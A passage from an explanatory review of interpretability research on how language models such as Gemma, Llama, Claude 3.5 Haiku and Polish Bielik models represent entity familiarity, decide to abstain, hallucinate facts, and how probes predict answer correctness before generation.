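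These examples suggest a simpler explanation. "Turquoise" is an unlikely word before "Submarine", so the features might only track how predictable each token is. Ferrando and colleagues checked this on ordinary web text and found almost no correlation between the features' activations and the probability of the token, at most 0.07 in three models. They also tried 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. Such titles are real, so nobody designed them to look fake:

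| Model | Known-name feature fires | Unknown-name feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

The features respond to new titles as expected, but in the Gemma models the unknown-name feature does not activate on almost half of them. Some of those titles may also have appeared in the training data, since songs often share names.

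### Steering with the features

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which only continues text. Google later trained the chat version to decline some questions, partly to reduce invented answers. Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the base model's features affect these refusals by steering the chat model on 100 questions about unknown names. They added each feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the template tokens that follow the question.

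Activating the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B abstain almost every time, even on a question about a well-known basketball player. Activating the known-name feature slightly reduced abstention and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss.

They also removed the unknown-name direction from the model's weights. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, they subtracted the part of its output that lies along the direction d:

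new W = W − W d dᵀ

No layer could then write along d, and abstention fell sharply. This result is better evidence than the effect of adding the feature, because it shows that the chat model's usual abstentions depend on something along that direction. It also suggests that chat training reused a signal the base model had already learned.

The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-name feature did not reduce abstention at all. Stronger steering does not always produce more abstention. One prompt for Gemma 2 2B was a question about where Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model, was born. Without steering, the model answered Berlin. At a strength of 200 it replied that it had no access to such information, and at 400 that it could not find anything about him. At 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and at 700 its reply was a request for the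 correct spelling of his name. The main experiments used strengths of 400 to 550.

### Less attention to unfamiliar names

The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name into its last token. Later heads attend to that token and move facts about the name to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such head in layer 20 promotes "NBA", "basketball" and "Clippers".

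Ferrando and colleagues found that these later heads pay more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature to a known name reduced attention to that name, and adding the known-name feature to an unknown name increased it.

They compared the effect of each change with that of ten random features. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name feature reduced attention significantly more than nine of the ten, and in Llama more than all ten. In Gemma 2 9B, it reduced attention significantly more than only one, although the model's second-best unknown-name feature did so for nine.

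When a name is unfamiliar, the model may therefore retrieve less about it and be more likely to abstain. The researchers measured these effects in separate experiments, so it is unclear whether the model abstains because it retrieves few facts or because the feature also affects the reply in another way.

The entity features had much less effect when Gemma 2 2B was asked directly whether it was sure it knew a player or film. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering with the features shifted this preference only slightly.

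### A different feature just before the answer

Familiarity is a property of the name, but a model can also be unsure of a particular answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked for this uncertainty at a later point, in the template token just before the reply. They kept only questions that the model had answered and searched for features whose activation differed between correct and wrong answers. Their measure was the t-statistic:

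t = (mean activation on correct answers − mean activation on errors) / standard error of that difference

A large value, positive or negative, means the gap between the averages is large compared with the variation within each group. As before, the researchers judged each feature by its weakest result across the types of name.

The best feature in the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.732. The test excluded questions about players because the model declined nearly all of them. In general text, the feature fires on statements about undisclosed facts, such as that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation" or that a patient's condition "was not disclosed". Gemma 2 9B has similar features.

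The familiarity features separate known from unknown names at the end of the name. The uncertainty feature is measured after the whole question and separates right from wrong answers, so it could warn of an error even when the question is about a famous person. This comparison does not measure how well familiarity itself predicts a correct answer.

### The default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The work on Gemma identified features but traced only part of the route from a name to an abstention. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced more of that route in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

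Their method replaces the model's MLPs with a network of 30 million features that approximately reproduces the MLPs' output. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature promotes or inhibits later features and the next word. They discard the weak connections and manually group features with similar meanings. The resulting attribution graph is a hypothesis about how the original model produced that word. They test it by changing features in the original model.

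One prompt asked which sport Michael Batkin plays and requested a one-word answer. Claude apologized and replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. The graph for the start of the apology contains these steps:

1. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format alone is enough to do this.
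2. The name, together with a general feature for first names, activates "unknown name" features, which push the "can't answer" features higher.
3. The word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport.
4. The "can't answer" features outweigh that push, and the reply begins with an apology.

When the same question names Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, leaving them weak or inactive, and Claude answers "Basketball". One pathway promotes that word through the Jordan features, and another promotes sports in general.

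In this account, the model treats a name as unfamiliar, and a question as one it cannot answer, until something it recognizes overrides that default. It therefore doesn't need to detect that it lacks information about Batkin. The default seems to come from chat training. When the researchers gave Claude the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball".

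Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features directly. Boosting the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin question made Claude name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Inhibiting the "known answer" features on the Jordan question sometimes led to replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", but activating the "unknown name" features on the same question did not make Claude abstain. The changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, which the researchers take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

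### A familiar name without the facts

The same circuit can explain why a model invents an answer. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Anthropic study, it replied that it could not confidently name one.

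For Batson, none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active. When Lindsey and colleagues activated them, Claude invented a paper for him too. For Karpathy, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the "can't answer" features more active, and Claude abstained. So recognizing Karpathy's name seems to have turned off Claude's default of abstaining, even though Claude could not recall a paper of his.

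A toy version with invented numbers shows how a weak signal can be enough:

unfamiliar = 1 − known

can't answer = 1 + unfamiliar − known

Neither value can fall below 0. The push to give some answer has a strength of 1, so the model abstains if "can't answer" is above 1.

| Case | Known | Unfamiliar | Can't answer | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | 0 | 1 | 2 | Abstains |
| Jordan | 2 | 0 | 0 | Answers |
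| Karpathy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Invents a paper |
| Batkin, with "known" raised to 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Invents a sport |
| Jordan, with "unfamiliar" raised to 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Still answers |

Karpathy's "known" signal is less than a third of Jordan's, yet it is enough to push "can't answer" below the cutoff. The "unknown name" features may have failed to make Claude abstain on the Jordan question because the "known" features were still inhibiting "can't answer" directly, as in the last row. The toy version is too simple, though, because removing Jordan's "known" signal from it would produce a plain abstention, whereas Claude only sometimes replied with a word that suggested doubt.

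Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about calling this self-knowledge. The model may only be guessing from the name what it is likely to know. That guess works well for Jordan's sport, which almost any text about him would mention, but less well for the title of a paper.

### Role-play can also trigger "I don't know"

Claude can also activate features for not knowing when it does know the answer. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (August 2025), a researcher told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied "I don't know!" and suggested playing with blocks. When given no role, or told that it was a graduate student, it correctly simplified the root to 3√3.

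In the attribution graph, "preschool student" activates features for preschool-age children, which activate features for speaking as a child. These make "I don't know" more likely, as does another feature that marks problems that cannot easily be solved. That feature was also active with the graduate-student instruction, but Claude still answered, so it does not cause abstention by itself. It was inactive for the square root of 25, which Claude worked out even with the preschool instruction. Boosting the feature on that question made abstention more likely.

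The example covers a single prompt, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like preliminary results shared by a colleague at a lab meeting. But it does show that an abstention signal can have causes other than missing knowledge. A detector based on the "I don't know" feature would wrongly indicate that Claude cannot simplify the square root of 27.

### What the tracing method misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published examples from those successes. The replacement network also does not reproduce the model exactly, and the graphs represent the difference with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.

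The method copies the original model's attention patterns and treats them as fixed, so its graphs cannot show why a head attended strongly to one name and weakly to another. Ferrando and colleagues found such a difference in Gemma. If Claude also retrieves fewer facts about unfamiliar names because it attends to them less, these graphs would not reveal the cause.

Each graph also describes only one prompt. In a joint review with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare the graphs to execution traces. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds in general. The Batkin and Jordan graphs show the default operating in two conversations. The claim that it operates in every conversation is based on the finding that the features that turn it on are active whenever the prompt has the chat format.

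The interventions in Claude provide useful evidence, but some of their effects follow from the method itself. The researchers hold features at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so changes before that layer automatically match the graph. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's replies.

### The default in open models

Several groups have rebuilt the tracing method for open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the method reproduced many of the original findings in small models. For example, Gemma 2 2B represents Texas as the state containing Dallas before it outputs Austin as the capital. Their main examples do not include familiar and unfamiliar names.

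A forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, describes a small attempt to repeat the Jordan and Batkin comparison. The base model gave "basketball" a 73% probability for Jordan, while its top guess for Batkin was golf, at 12%. It showed no tendency to decline to answer. This fits the results from Claude, which also guessed a sport without the chat format.

The post's author then added the 4,697 features active only for Jordan to the Batkin prompt. At double their strength, "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 12.5% and became the top prediction. At five times their strength, the prediction broke down. This is weak evidence for a familiarity circuit, because features specific to Jordan probably include many that represent basketball. The removal tests did not support such a circuit. Removing the same features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by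 30 points, but removing an equal number of random features lowered it by 29. Another 106 features were active for Jordan, Obama and Einstein but for none of the invented names, and removing them had almost no effect.

Results from chat models do not clearly match the default in Claude either. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They subtracted the score of the most likely word to begin an abstention from that of the most likely word to begin an answer, and split the difference into contributions from each attention head and MLP. Through roughly the first 80% of the layers, the contributions favoured answering, even on questions where the model went on to abstain, and the push towards abstention came in the late layers.

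This looks like the opposite of a model that abstains by default, but the measure only captures a component's direct effect on the choice of the first word. A "can't answer" feature could be active much earlier and affect that word only through later layers. Also, the questions were about missing passages and unknowable facts, where the familiarity of a name may matter little. So the work neither supports nor rules out a default like Claude's in these models.

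### Do the features matter at normal strength?

The steering vectors in Gemma were about twice as long as the activations they changed. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the same known-name and unknown-name features matter at naturally occurring strengths. They first confirmed the original results. On new names, the features separated known from unknown with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.75. Strong steering with the unknown-name feature raised abstention in the Gemma 2 2B chat model from 33% to 79%.

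They then changed the unknown-name feature only at the last token of the name. Raising it to near the top of its natural range increased abstention by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Raising it to the extreme value reached in the original steering increased abstention by 12 points. The original steering also altered every token between the name and the reply, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

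Swapping values between questions gave a similar result. Che and Li matched 148 questions about unknown names with questions of the same form about known ones. The model abstained on 41 more of the unknown ones. They copied a feature's value from each unknown name to its known partner and measured how much of this gap appeared, then copied in the other direction and measured how much disappeared:

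| Feature | Extra abstentions when copied to known names | Abstentions lost when copied to unknown names |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature | 5 of 41 | 3 of 41 |
| Known-name feature | 2 of 41 | 8 of 41 |

None of these effects was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Another test compared common and rare names for the same thing. Gemma answered more accurately about the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* when the question used its full name rather than the abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, the difference was 11.2 points. Copying the whole activation at the end of the name from the common version to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the known-name feature recovered none. Almost all the information in the activation that improved accuracy is therefore outside this feature.

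The difference-in-means direction between known and unknown names captured more. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value from unknown to known names reproduced 89% of the gap in abstention, but copying it from known to unknown names removed only 7%. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. One reading is that the direction is almost enough to trigger abstention in Llama, but other tokens or layers carry the same information, so the model usually still abstains after this value is replaced. In Gemma, abstention would then depend more on the direction but also need something else.

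These results weaken the claim that a single feature acts as the switch, but they do not show that the model ignores familiarity. They also fit somewhat poorly with the weight-removal experiment, in which abstention fell sharply, but that experiment blocked the direction at every layer and token, whereas the swaps changed one token at one layer.

### Other familiarity signals in Gemma

A feature that detects unfamiliar names well may have no effect on the reply. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a feature in layer 22 of the Gemma 2 2B chat model that fired on 88% of questions about invented things and on none of those about real ones. Amplifying it up to 50 times did not change how often the model abstained. This may be partly because two of the main heads that retrieve facts in this model are in layers 18 and 20, so a change in layer 22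 comes too late to affect them. The unknown-name feature that did steer the model is earlier, in layer 15. The invented names in this test, such as the country "Norlandia", were easy to spot, so the layer 22 feature may respond partly to how a name sounds.

The clearest control over abstention comes from a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked it in Polish about 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. The familiarity direction was the difference in mean layer-30 activations between the well-known athletes and the other two groups.

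| Athletes | Abstention without steering | Abstention after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Well known, steered towards "unfamiliar" | 24% | 100% |
| Obscure and invented, steered towards "familiar" | 73% | 0% |

In the second case the model wrote fluent but invented biographies. Random directions of the same size produced garbled text and no abstentions. The vectors were much smaller than those in the Gemma 2 experiments. Brzezinka reports strength in units of the activation's length divided by √3840 (about 62). A strength of 24, which made the model abstain on every well-known athlete, is therefore about 39% of the activation's length, and a strength of 8, which stopped abstention, is about 13%.

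Still, the experiment applied the vector at every token, including those of the reply, and derived the direction from the same athletes it tested. The results show that a familiarity direction can control abstention in this model but, as Brzezinka acknowledges, not that the model's own familiarity signal normally does so.

The same study found familiarity signals in models that never abstained. Probes on Qwen3 and on two families adapted to Polish, Bielik and PLLuM, distinguished real names from invented ones, yet the largest model tested in each family never abstained in 1,600 answers. Gemma-4-12B abstained in 52% to 64% of its answers about real athletes, writers and musicians but in only 3% of those about cities. Whether an unfamiliar name leads to abstention therefore depends on the familiarity signal, the model and the kind of thing the name refers to.

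## Does familiarity with an entity mean the model knows the facts?

Claude 3.5 Haiku recognized Andrej Karpathy's name but credited him with a paper he did not write. Recognizing a name is therefore different from knowing the facts about the person. A signal that researchers measure before the model answers could track name recognition, factual knowledge, or whether the answer will be true.

Exposure is how often a name appeared in the training data. Recall is the model's ability to retrieve the fact a question asks for. Truth is whether its answer is correct. The three tend to go together, because the more often text mentions a person, the more facts it usually contains about them. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give an example where they don't. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu".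 Exposure is high and the model has retrieved a real association with Obama, but the answer is false.

Recall can fail because the fact is missing from the model's weights or because the model doesn't retrieve it. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) found that models gave many wrong answers to questions whose right answers they had stored. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), the strongest models store over 95% of the facts in a Wikipedia-based benchmark, and their recall failures mostly involve rare facts or facts asked about in reverse. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded a model's rare correct answers made the model give them reliably. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model never learned the fact.

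Activations also carry information about how often a term appeared in the training data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) predicts this frequency from features of a model's representations. These features contain information about frequency that the model's output probabilities lack.

### Familiar names in four Polish models

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured familiarity and accuracy on the same names. The study used four models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters from Bielik, a family of Polish chat models. For each of four types of name (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), Brzezinka collected 42 well-known names, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones. Each model received 504 prompts, one per name, asking who or what the name refers to and requesting a one-sentence answer.

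Brzezinka trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt, and also tried a measure of how widely activity spreads across the neurons in a layer's MLP. The idea was that retrieving a memory might involve a few strongly active neurons, while inventing an answer might spread activity over many. If neuron i has activation aᵢ, its share of the total activity is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / (a₁² + a₂² + …)

Two formulas turn these shares into a measure of spread:

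IPR = p₁² + p₂² + …

S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is high when a few neurons dominate, and 1/IPR gives the effective number of active neurons. The entropy S is high when activity is spread out. For example, four neurons with activations (1, 1, 1, 1) have an IPR of 0.25, an effective number of 4 and an entropy of 1.39. With activations (3, 1, 1, 1), the IPR is 0.58, the effective number is 1.7 and the entropy is 0.84.

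The formulas need no labels, but Brzezinka used labels to choose the best layer and the better of the two measures. With dozens of layers and only 84 names per comparison, this choice can produce a good score by chance. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure, 5% of the runs scored above about 0.70, so 0.70 is a fairer baseline than 0.5. Brzezinka also reports an AUROC of 0.1 as 0.9, so a high score shows that activity spreads differently for familiar and unfamiliar names, but not that it spreads more for unfamiliar ones.

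Here are the results for athletes. The familiarity columns show the AUROC for separating well-known from invented names, and the last two columns show how many of the 42 well-known athletes the model described correctly in all five sampled answers.

| Model | Familiarity, from spread | Familiarity, from probe | Correct, strict grading | Correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0 | 6 |
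| 4.5B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 0.99 | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 19 | 33 |

The smallest model's activations separate famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, yet the model rarely describes the famous ones without error. It often identifies the person correctly but adds an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The counts of correct answers under strict grading are probably somewhat too low, because the grader also failed answers cut off by the 64-token limit. Lenient grading did not penalize the cutoff but still rejected major invented achievements.

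Invented names might be easy to detect because they look odd, so Brzezinka compared well-known athletes with obscure real ones. The spread measures still separated the two groups, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00. The measures also separated obscure names from invented ones, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.82, although the models should know almost nothing about either. Something about the invented names is therefore detectable in some of the models, but it cannot explain the separation between well-known and obscure real athletes.

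### Transfer between athletes, cities, writers and musicians

Probes trained on one type of name worked well on the others, with average AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99 depending on the model. The large drops all involved cities. For instance, a probe trained on cities reached only 0.64 on athletes in the 7B model. The questions about people began with the Polish for "Who is", and those about cities with "What is", so the wording could have caused these drops.

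To check whether wording caused the poor transfer, Brzezinka asked about cities and writers with the same neutral opening, "What do you know about". Probes trained on writers then worked almost perfectly on cities in all four models. Probes trained on cities still did worse on writers, with AUROCs from 0.98 in the smallest model down to 0.82 in the largest. Wording therefore explains the poor transfer from writers to cities, but not all of the poor transfer from cities to writers.

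### Predicting errors about famous people

The table does not show that familiarity stops improving at 1.5 billion parameters, because separating Lewandowski from an invented athlete is so easy that larger models have no room to improve on the smallest one. Familiarity and accuracy are also measured on different scales, so the shapes of their curves are hard to compare.

As a better test, Brzezinka checked whether the familiarity measures predict which of the 42 famous athletes each model will describe wrongly, using three cutoffs for how many of the five answers had to be correct. In the eight combinations of model and cutoff with enough athletes in both groups, the spread measures scored 0.68 to 0.78, little above what shuffled labels gave on twice as many names. New probes trained to predict errors varied widely. One scored 0.93 in the 11B model, where only nine athletes were in the error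 group, and another scored 0.58 in the 1.5B model, where the groups were nearly equal. There are too few athletes to rule out a useful signal.

Brzezinka also sampled five answers per athlete and measured how much their meanings varied, a method called semantic entropy. This measure predicted errors with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. But the test included obscure and invented athletes, for whom errors are easier to predict, so the comparison with the spread measures is not a fair one.

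### Degrees of familiarity

A follow-up study by Brzezinka, which includes the steering experiment on Gemma-4-12B, replaced the easy contrast with a scale of popularity. It used 1,200 real Polish names and 240 invented ones, and divided the real names into ten groups by their Polish Wikipedia page views over a year. Brzezinka trained probes to separate the three most popular groups from the invented names, then tested whether the probes' scores also followed popularity among all the real names. The test used rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the names in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

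| Model family | Training on Polish | Correlation of familiarity with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik, 4 models | Polish from the start | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM, 3 models | Extra Polish training on existing models | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-4, 2 models | Multilingual | 0.09 |
| Qwen3, 3 models | Multilingual | −0.01 to 0.11 |

In Bielik, the correlation rose with every increase in model size, so familiarity becomes finer in larger models of this family. Size alone is not enough, since the correlation in Qwen3 stayed near zero up to 14 billion parameters. The PLLuM models give better evidence that exposure matters, because Brzezinka also tested two of the base models they were built from. Extra training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other.

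The same study tested whether the signal depends on the language of the question. Brzezinka kept the Polish names but translated the words around them into English. Probes trained in one language kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC in the other. When the test names were also new to the probe, Bielik's probes kept at least 98%, but Gemma's kept only 74% to 93%. Because the names never changed, these results show that the signal persists when the words around a name change language, but they don't show that it works across languages in general.

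Familiarity also predicted accuracy better on this wider range of names. Bielik-11B answered correctly 6% of the time in the least popular group and 68% in the most popular. Its probe score separated real names that the model mostly got wrong from those it mostly got right with an AUROC of 0.76, and helped predict errors even after Brzezinka accounted for page views and type of name. This is compatible with the poor results on famous athletes, because a signal can distinguish people the model knows well from people it barely knows and still predict poorly which famous people the model will get wrong.

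Making an entity seem familiar to a model does not give it the missing facts, since steering Gemma-4-12B towards "familiar" only made it invent biographies. A later direction, computed from the difference between questions the model declined and questions it answered, was nearly perpendicular to the familiarity direction (cosine −0.14). Subtracting this later direction halved abstention on unfamiliar athletes, but adding it did not make the model abstain on famous ones.

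Signals for a particular person are more closely tied to recall than signals of general familiarity, which seem to affect whether a model answers. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) located neurons that respond to individual entities. Suppressing these neurons impaired recall of facts about the matching entity, and activating a single one was often enough to make the model recall such facts.

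### Errors that resemble correct recall

Cheang and colleagues offer an explanation for why errors about famous people are hard to detect. They had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as the one about Obama's birthplace, then sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the name. They measured this by blocking later tokens from attending to the name and recording how much the next-word probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

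Answering "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace is an example of an associated error. An unassociated error might be answering "Portland" for the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, a person the model has no information about. The model still outputs a city because the sentence calls for one, but her name has little effect on which city.

The mix of answers in Llama depends strongly on how popular the person or thing is, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views:

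| Popularity | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular group | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Least popular group | 5% | 1% | 94% |

Associated errors make up 29% of all errors for the most popular group of names and about 1% for the least popular. Cheang and colleagues therefore warn that associated errors may be a substantial share of the errors users see. Even in the most popular group, though, unassociated errors are more than twice as common.

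In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models choosing between two scientists made fewer errors when the wrong one was more famous, so models do not simply choose whatever is most famous.

Inside Llama, associated errors look much like correct answers. The activations at the name are about equally large, and a similar amount of information passes from the name to the end of the prompt. By layer 25, the average pairwise cosine similarity of last-token activations is about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but about 0.5 among unassociated errors. In unassociated errors, little information about the name reaches the last token, so the activations there mostly reflect the sentence template. As a result, these errors cluster together and are easier to detect.

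Cheang and colleagues then trained separate detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's activations | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the name | 0.48 | 0.87 |

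Training the model to abstain produced the same split. After Llama was trained to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. It declined questions that had led to associated errors about as often as those it had answered correctly (28% and 30%). When it was trained instead to decline questions that had led to associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

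Part of this similarity follows from the labels, because the researchers defined associated errors by their strong dependence on the name, which correct answers usually share. They acknowledge this for the attention results and point to the activations at the name and at the last token as independent evidence. However, the last-token activations are not fully independent, because they receive information about the name through attention. The cutoff also puts some errors in the unassociated group even though they depend on the name as much as many correct answers do. The experiment supports the claim that errors produced through strong associations are hard to detect, but the exact percentages would change with the cutoff.

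### Predicting accuracy from the question alone

Other researchers have predicted accuracy quite well before the model writes anything. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, did so from a name without even asking a question. Their probe, KEEN, reads the name's last token in the sentence "This document describes [name]". It averages rescaled activations from three layers, about three quarters of the way through the model, into a list z and computes

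predicted accuracy = σ(θ · z)

where θ holds the learned weights and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The target is the share of questions about that name that the model answers correctly, from an average of 5.3 questions each for 3,472 people and things.

Across six models, KEEN's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for Wikipedia page views. KEEN therefore captures more than public popularity. But it gives each name a single score, so it cannot predict that a model will know Napoleon's birthplace but not his military academy.

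KEEN also seems to measure stored knowledge more than successful recall. When Gottesman and Geva trained LLaMA2 7B further on text about one person, its accuracy on questions about that person and the KEEN score both rose. Accuracy fell for some other people, including 85 for whom it dropped from 50% to 24% while the KEEN score stayed almost constant. Moving the middle-layer activations past most of the later layers restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, so the model still had the information but its later layers no longer retrieved it.

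Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, predicted whether a model would answer individual questions correctly. They computed the difference in means between questions the model got right and those it got wrong, and scored new questions along that direction. They trained the direction on the trivia dataset TriviaQA in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then applied it unchanged to other datasets. For comparison, they trained a classifier that uses only a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate model. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

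| Test questions | Direction | Question text only |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K math word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text classifier did better than the direction in five of the six models, so good results there don't require the model's activations. The direction transferred much better than the text classifier to birth years, cities and arithmetic, but it nearly failed on math word problems, which take several steps of reasoning. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also counted replies of "I don't know" as wrong, and the questions that produced them had the lowest scores. In models that gave such replies, some of the signal may predict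 abstention.

Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, avoid training a probe. They ask the model whether it can answer the question accurately and calculate the probability of "Yes" from its activations at many layers and tokens. Their score is

confidence = Σ w(n, ℓ) × P("Yes" at token n and layer ℓ)

where the weights w are largest at the last token and layer. Averaged over two sets of factual questions and one of math problems, the AUROC was 0.60 to 0.67 in three models. These scores are modest, but the method took only 0.3 seconds per math problem in one model, while methods that need a full answer took about 10 seconds or more.

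All such predictors may partly learn which questions are hard for any model. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) concludes that activations contribute much less than earlier work reported, once one accounts for what can be predicted from the question alone. How much the question alone predicts varies by subject. In *HARISSA* (2026), a classifier given only the question predicted success with an AUROC of 0.74 on a set of reasoning tasks, but only 0.53 on medical questions. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that the length of a programming prompt predicted success better than chance, and removed its linear effect from the activations before training a probe.

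### How far the results conflict

Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect recall and not truth, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe a "correctness direction". Their measurements conflict less than these descriptions do. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.9 on unassociated errors and 0.5 on associated ones. Its overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind is. Associated errors were 16% of all errors in Llama, which gives

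0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.84

So a detector can predict accuracy well overall and still be useless for associated errors.

The datasets also make it hard to separate familiarity from correctness. All the questions about notable people ask for a birth year, so they differ mainly in the person. A direction that tracked only how much a model knows about each person would therefore predict correctness well. The highest-scoring answers from Mistral 7B fit this reading. The top correct answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and one of the top wrong answers was about A. A. Milne, whose birth year the model gave as 1892 instead of 1882.

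Cheang and colleagues tested this more directly with a probe on the same kind of name activations that KEEN uses. The probe scored 0.91 for unassociated errors and 0.65 for associated ones in Llama, and 0.81 and 0.57 in Mistral. So KEEN's good correlations may come mostly from separating well-known names from little-known ones.

Researchers still disagree somewhat about whether activations carry any information about truth beyond this. Cheang and colleagues' best probe still reached 0.69 on associated errors in Llama, which is too weak to rely on but clearly above chance. More of this information may appear after the model writes its answer, since *HARISSA* found that activations after the answer predict correctness better than those before it.

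Researchers could learn more by asking a model many questions about the same person, which would hold familiarity with the name constant, and testing whether a signal separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. KEEN cannot pass this test because it gives only one score per name. Brzezinka asked only one question about each athlete, which is too few for this test.

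## Signals that a question is ambiguous

A model that has learned all the relevant facts can still answer a question badly because the question could mean several things. For example, the answer to "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" is LeBron James for basketball and Alex Bregman for baseball. A model that can answer correctly for either sport will often give one name instead of a clarifying question.

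Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, tested whether a model's activations can be used to identify ambiguous questions before the model answers. They could identify these questions with 89% to 97% accuracy from very few numbers in the activation, and two of the models needed only one number. However, the clear questions tended to be longer because they contained added detail, and there is also reason to suspect that at least one of these numbers responds to length.

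### From question pairs to single neurons

The questions come in pairs from two datasets. For AmbigQA, annotators took real Google queries that could be read in several ways and wrote a version for each reading, such as "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?" In SituatedQA, the missing detail is a time or place, so "Who was the president in 1989?" becomes "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" Zhang and colleagues used 400 questions of each kind for training and 1,000 for testing, with the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B.

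The method has five steps:

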